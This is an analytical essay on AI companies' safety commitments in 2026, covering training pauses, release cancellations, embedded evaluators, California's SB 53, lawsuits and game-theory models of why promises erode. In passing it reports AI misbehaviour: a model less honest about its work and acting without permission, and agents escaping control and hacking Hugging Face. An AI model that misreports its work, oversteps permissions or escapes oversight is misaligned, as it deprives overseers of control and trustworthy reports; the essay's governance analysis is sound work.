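The pause lasted at most 11 days if the incident happened on 20 September, as IANS reports, because OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September.) OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Outside checks were therefore producing useful results, but the public learned of them too late to question the decision to resume.

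### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those in the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her remarks from the Wall Street Journal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

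OpenAI's framework did not require the cancellation, because its thresholds concern dangerous abilities rather than honesty. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want a system that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI still sacrificed a release at a time when, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models.

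OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. If so, skipping a version did not leave OpenAI behind for long.

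The new model was also more dangerous in one respect. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and, for the first time with a public model, High for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Customers can test how honest GPT-6.2 Astra is, but they can't compare it with the version OpenAI withheld.

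### Anthropic's withheld model and paused training

Anthropic had withheld a model for longer. In April it announced Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

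The main thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework concerned weapons and automated AI research, so its own rules don't seem to have required it to restrict Mythos. The restriction is also easier to check than a pause in training, because anyone could see that Mythos was not on general sale. But outsiders can't confirm that the model was ready in February. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also says an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos despite the restriction, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

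At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's own announcement said it had also halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. The company had deleted its promise to pause unilaterally six months earlier, so it paused without a commitment to do so. OpenAI was slowing down at about the same time, which probably reduced the competitive disadvantage to either company.

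### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would admit embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would work together to control the pace of development.
- The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

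Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Embedded evaluators could do a lot to solve the verification problem. Someone inside the company could see when a training run was due to start, whether it had started and why the date had changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord "advocated similar steps". That description is generous, because the accord does not require its auditors to be embedded.

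The access has also been narrower than promised. According to Mowshowitz, both companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with limited access, evaluators could still confirm that a company had delayed a training run without learning how it trains its models. But they would have trouble judging whether the company's safeguards were adequate if it chose what they could see.

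From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic by examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. The study began before Amodei's proposal, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

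Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information. METR says it removed most of the evidence that was most useful for the conclusions. McCandlish admitted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That concern is reasonable, but readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

### The six-week delay

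On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

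Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, where it said it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, whereas the essay presented it as an example of responsible conduct.

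The prospectus is also evidence in Anthropic's favour. As Tech Trenches accepts, a company can face legal penalties for a false statement to investors, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic can reasonably call the delay both a commercial risk and a safety measure, since it would not be much of a sacrifice if it carried no risk.

The prospectus does not show whether Anthropic could have started in November. One sceptic, quoted by Freedom Bunker, suggests that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. If so, Anthropic gave up little or nothing by making the safety decision. An evaluator who had seen the company's plans in October could determine whether it had been on schedule.

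Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed ten days before the company's shares began trading. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is a fair description of what Amodei had asked for. The pretraining delay would mainly affect later products, so it put little current revenue at risk, although the hold on new releases could reduce sales sooner.

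Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Some funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock joined several indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, and to give people time to study each new model.

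Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. Anthropic's shorter wait is understandable if rivals don't wait at all, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. But Anthropic has not yet taken on most of the delay that it wants the law to impose on everyone.

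Even a two-week wait may matter when new models arrive often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three internal models whose training finished between July and October. If a new model arrives every five or six weeks, a 14-day wait keeps it out of this research for at least a third of the time before the next one. With a 90-day wait, researchers would always be using a model at least one generation old.

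The rule is hard to check because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. For example, a better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and more useful. Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check compliance during the 14 days or publish a record of how the company used the model.

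### Whether Anthropic is slowing down

METR's findings, published on 5 November, are the strongest reason to doubt that these measures have slowed AI development much. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

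These estimates are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that measuring easily checked tasks may have exaggerated the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR also considered employees' claims that they worked 12 times as fast to be very weak evidence, partly because the claims came from informal polls.

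A six-week delay has a limited effect on Anthropic, which is developing models much faster than it did a year ago. If it worked twice as fast as before but lost six full weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress in that year as it previously made in about 21 months. Even this probably exaggerates the loss, because smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes.

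The acceleration could also affect Anthropic's obligations. Its remaining promises to delay apply only to models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed METR found, AI alone would account for progress at about 1.8 times the old rate. That is just short of the required doubling, and the gap is well within the margin of error. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

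If she is right and Anthropic also has a significant lead, the company's policy may require a delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The postponement Amodei presented as voluntary might then be partly required. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the policy, which would let outsiders compare the company's answer with METR's evidence.

### The "race to the top"

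Amodei defends Anthropic's presence at the frontier with an argument he calls the "race to the top". He reasons that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it, so a careful company can reduce it by showing that safer methods work and pressing others to adopt them. One way he applies this pressure is by asking new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

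He acknowledges a conflict in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, arguing that if Anthropic can influence others from second place, it has less reason to race for first. Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as safer practices, which is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also doubts the recruitment evidence, because some candidates may praise a safety practice mainly to show that they fit the company's culture. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has the more basic objection that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he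 should not be running Anthropic.

Events in 2026 partly support Amodei. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. There is less evidence that rivals copy a slowdown. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI announced no new delay when it published its own essay hours after his second. Companies seem more willing to copy a practice that improves their reputation than one that slows them down.

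The November essays also contain new promises to stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither essay specifies what evidence would make the company stop, whereas Anthropic's abandoned pledge named tests whose results would trigger a pause.

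### Why both companies want binding rules

A law could reduce the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI says its September pause caused, because every American developer would face similar burdens. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait. It would also let the government stop models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

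OpenAI's position is less definite. In June it said that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal requirements. But the November essay calls for shared standards without mentioning legislation. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Without a law, a company could refuse to join such a scheme or leave when the limits began to cost it money.

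Critics suspect the companies also want protection from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says rules that only firms with large legal teams can afford would help the existing leaders. He also asks who would control a regulator with the power to shut down AI systems. Amodei's proposal applies only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies. But a new company trying to catch up would have to pay for the same tests and delays with much less money.

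Another objection is that an American law would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips and has enough of a lead to take precautions. He puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so his reply supports a short pause better than a long one.

Anthropic's lobbying raises a further doubt. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on reporting and outside evaluation. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. The essay describes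 a considerably stronger law than the draft did, but it names no bill that would create the speed limit. If Congress takes up such a bill, Anthropic's lobbying on it will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.

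## Laws that attach to company promises

A company's voluntary promise can later gain legal force. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subject. The European Union has a code of practice that companies may sign to help show that they are meeting existing duties. Older laws against misleading customers and investors also cover claims about safety. All of these make it riskier to break a promise, but California's law does much less to stop a company from weakening one.

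### What SB 53 requires

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first US law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the law's text, the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported enough. It therefore made publishing them compulsory but left most of their content to the companies.

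The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights.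 But the law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop at any of them.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model. If this rule had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card. Google might have argued that the release was experimental, since the law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would have been hard to argue for a product open to the general public.

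Some of the other duties require developers to inform the state rather than the public. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It might not protect an employee who revealed a broken promise about something else, such as research spending.

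A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its safety practices, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt, but the law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

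SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap, because they generally count losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic damage.

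New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Three state laws are more durable than one, because a company would still have obligations elsewhere if one state repealed its law. But Congress could override all three. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

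### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for hacking ability. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

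OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

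Several outsiders rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She writes for the Midas Project, which made the accusation, so her account comes from one side of the dispute. Its most awkward detail for OpenAI is the company's acknowledgment, in its own safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

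The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public outcome is known. Under SB 53, a court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant, but only if the attorney general sued. By contrast, when xAI exempted a coding model from its rule on lying in 2025, nobody outside the company had clear authority to rule on the exemption.

The likely penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion when Gallagher wrote, so a $1 million penalty would be like a $1 fine for someone with $730,000. Several violations would bring a larger penalty, and a public ruling that OpenAI had broken its safety rules might hurt the company more than the fine.

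OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute. If it thought the safeguards were unnecessary, it could have changed the framework before the release and explained why. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### Weakening a framework instead of breaking it

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need permission for the change, and the law sets no standard that the justification must meet. The table shows how SB 53 appears to apply to five kinds of conduct by a large developer.

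| What the developer does | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| Releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires | Yes |
| Removes the requirement first, and publishes the change and its reasons on time | No |
| Removes the requirement without telling anyone | Yes, if the change is material |
| Covers all ten topics in vague terms | Probably not |
| Breaks a promise made in a separate voluntary policy | Not in itself, but a misleading statement about it could be |

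The law may therefore reward vague drafting. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without monitoring how customers use them. One company's framework promised to monitor every such model, while the other's promised only to "consider appropriate monitoring". Only the first company has clearly broken the law, and it can protect itself next time by copying the second's wording. A numerical limit, like xAI's limit on lying, is especially easy for a court to enforce, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove it.

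Anthropic reduced its legal exposure by publishing a second document. According to Gallagher, it issued a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. She says the framework is much thinner than the policy and defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge weeks later, it did not weaken the framework it had written to satisfy the law.

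Anthropic could reasonably defend having two documents. If every ambitious goal became legally enforceable, companies would have a reason to stop writing them down. SB 53 also still applies indirectly to the voluntary policy, because it bars a company from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can therefore drop a safeguard from the policy, but it can't falsely claim to be using it.

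Defenders of SB 53 can also point out that the duty to publish changes makes it harder for companies to back away from their commitments. A large developer that materially changed its legal framework without announcing it, as companies often did in the cases Zhu studied, would now break the law. Employees, customers and journalists can compare the company's stated reasons with what it changed, and a misleading justification might also be a violation. The duty probably discourages quiet retreats, but it would not stop a company willing to defend its retreat in public, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

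Rost uses a three-part test of accountability: outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. He thinks American medical device regulation passes, partly because the regulator can recall a product or withdraw its approval. If a company weakens its framework, SB 53 makes it publish the new version and explain the change, but doesn't let anyone reject the explanation.

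Audits would help outsiders check whether a company had followed its framework. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit of compliance. Gallagher argues that audits would achieve little if the standard is weak, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a compliance framework that is easy to follow. She suggests copying financial accounting, in which an expert board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision and auditors check companies against them.

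The policy writer Dean Ball sees the law's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical details, but she does not think companies should write their own rules either. An independent expert board would avoid both problems if it could keep up with the technology and resist industry pressure.

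California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for new laws that would include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

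### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies less on company promises and directly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it. Companies that do not sign still have the same duties and must show by other means that they meet them.

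As Gallagher notes, the code gives its signatories obligations similar to those in the Californian and New York laws. But a company gains less in Europe by weakening its framework, because its duty to reduce serious risks doesn't depend on the framework. Regulators can ask whether the weaker version is still good enough. The duty also remains if a company leaves the code.

The AI Act also allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. However, the Act's duties are broad, so the protection they provide depends on how strictly the European Commission interprets and enforces them.

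### Misleading the public

Consumer protection law can apply to safety claims that aren't in any framework, such as those in blog posts and interviews. It generally covers false or misleading claims about what a company is doing, not every broken promise. It could cover a company that falsely says it monitors all its tests, but might not cover one that promises to pause in an emergency and drops the promise two years later, because the company may have meant it at the time.

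California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack depends partly on claims about what the company was already doing. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It says OpenAI nevertheless ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. (The complaint says that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office, not to investors as Xinhua reported.)

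The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced, according to the Associated Press. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a penalty under SB 53. But the state will have to prove its claims, and it says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

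Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous, and argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. If courts accept this use of the warnings, companies may become less willing to speak openly about risks, and disclosure rules such as those in SB 53 would then matter more.

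The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Reuters' *California AG bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* quotes a senior official confirming the inquiry and calls it the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could challenge a false claim about safety. But the official said the inquiry concerns dangers to consumers, and its existence does not show that any company broke a promise.

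### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its risks, and investors can sue if its filing misleads them about something important. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

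A company has a reason to promise less in a filing if investors can sue over it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will allow embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. The filing discloses a training delay, but that does not commit Anthropic to another.

Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for six weeks, but secretly tests for only one week and earns more by releasing its models early. The public has faced a greater risk, but the shareholders may have lost nothing. They would have a strong claim mainly if the truth came out and the share price fell.

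## Why commitments erode and what keeps them in place

AI companies kept a few of their promises under heavy pressure and dropped others before they came due. The table compares eleven cases, and its entries on specificity and cost are rough judgements.

| Promise | How specific | Cost of keeping it | Who checks | Who can amend it | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | Fairly | Military contracts | Staff, informally | Google | Military demand, rivals | Google removed it |
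| OpenAI: no military use | Very | Military contracts | No one outside | OpenAI | Military demand | OpenAI deleted it |
| OpenAI: assist a careful rival | Partly | Huge, but not yet due | No one outside | OpenAI | None so far | Seems to be lapsing |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power | Exact share, vague schedule | Scarce chips every quarter | No one outside | OpenAI | Product teams | The team reportedly got far less |
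| White House commitments of 2023 | Mostly vague | Mostly low | Researchers, from public documents | No set procedure | Little | Uneven disclosure |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Very | Low | Watchdogs | Each company, for its own framework | A public deadline | Nine of 16 were roughly on time |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Very | Potentially huge | Mainly Anthropic | Its board | Rivals, unbuilt safeguards | Anthropic removed it |
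| xAI: limit on lying | Very | A delayed product | Anyone who sees the score | xAI | A new release | xAI exempted a model |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Fairly | Delayed research and sales | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | Astra's release | OpenAI applied it, but judged its own safeguards |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Partly | Worse terms for investors | Two attorneys general | OpenAI, within limits agreed with the states | Investors | Survived in reduced form |
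| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Very | Contracts and penalties | No one outside the military | Anthropic and the Pentagon | A government ultimatum | Anthropic kept them |

Precise wording did little to protect a commitment. Anthropic's pause pledge, xAI's limit on lying and OpenAI's ban on military use were among the clearest, and all three failed. Being easy to keep helped, since more than half of the Seoul signatories published a document on time. But Anthropic kept its military limits and OpenAI kept its nonprofit control, even though both were expensive to keep. Neither company could back out quietly, because OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring plan and Anthropic had to answer a public ultimatum. Publicity was not always enough, since Anthropic removed its pause pledge openly.

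### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why a company might drop safeguards that it would prefer everyone to keep. Two companies each decide whether to keep costly safeguards. Each cell lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second. Payoffs combine profit, reputation and anything else the companies care about.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
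| **Company keeps its safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company drops them** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two competing AI companies deciding whether to keep their safeguards can face a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each might get a payoff of 3 if both keep their safeguards and 1 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 5, perhaps because it reaches the market first, and the other gets 0. Each company does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, so both drop them and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

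A penalty of more than 2 for dropping safeguards reverses the result, making it better for a company to keep them whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2.5, a company that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping them. If its rival has dropped them too, it gets −1.5, which is less than the 0 it would get by keeping them. A penalty of 1.5 would make keeping safeguards worthwhile if the rival had dropped them, but a company would still gain by dropping its own if the rival kept them.

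If only one breach in five came to light, the penalty for a discovered breach would have to exceed 10.

### Repeated play and the chance of detection

AI companies face this choice with every new model, so a company that breaks its word on one model may lose its rival's cooperation on the next. Suppose each company keeps its safeguards until it detects a breach by the other, after which both drop them for good. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, and *q* the chance that a breach is detected.

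A company that always keeps its safeguards gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If it drops them once, it gets 5 now. After that, with probability *q*, it gets only 1 in every later round. Otherwise cooperation continues as before. Keeping is at least as good as dropping if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* [*q* × 1/(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*) × 3/(1 − *w*)].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and simplifying gives *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). If every breach comes to light, keeping the commitment is stable as long as the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If only a quarter of breaches come to light, the next round must count at least 0.8 as much. If no breach ever comes to light, no realistic weight on the next round is enough.

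This is the best argument for embedded evaluators and outside audits. They can make a promise more stable without any fine, because they make a breach easier to detect. But the punishment in this game is bad for the public, because when one company is careless, another responds by becoming careless too. A fine or a lost contract punishes the company that broke its promise without making anyone else less safe.

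Companies may also find it hard to organize a milder punishment among themselves. Amodei has said that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver before companies could coordinate the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The newsletter suggests that the accord's provision for regular meetings might serve as that waiver, but no court has confirmed this.

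Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version of repeated play. Two companies choose how fast to develop their models while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is stable and restraint is not. If it is high, a race by both companies is unstable because the leader gains by slowing down at least briefly. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

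In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down is the better choice if the rival would respond with restraint. So a company can sincerely prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down first.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can develop AI models internally for some time before its rival sees them. In much of the middle range, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough, since a long delay lets a company build a large lead before its rival can respond. The result matters for AI because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how great the danger is. Real developers disagree about that, and a company that thinks the risk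 is low has little reason to join the others in holding back.

### When the problem is trust

Now suppose a company that drops its safeguards alone gets 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. The company now does better by keeping its safeguards if its rival keeps them too, since 3 is more than 2, but it still does better by dropping them if its rival does. Each company therefore has reason to drop its safeguards only if it fears the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

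The answer now depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will keep its safeguards. Keeping safeguards is worth 3*p* on average and dropping them is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the company should keep its own if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If a lone dropper gets 5 instead, dropping is the better choice in a single round, however likely the rival is to keep its safeguards.

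If a company promises to keep its safeguards as long as its rival does, and the rival can check, both have a reason to comply. But this conditional promise would fail in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains most by breaking its word while its rival keeps its own.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

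- The companies trust each other to cooperate.
- Both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't.
- A company gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates.
- Both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

Each of these corresponds to *p* or to one of the payoffs. For example, if a government raised a lone careful company's payoff from 0 to 0.5, perhaps by giving it contracts, the trust needed in the stag hunt would fall from 50% to about 33%. The Pentagon did the opposite when it punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use.

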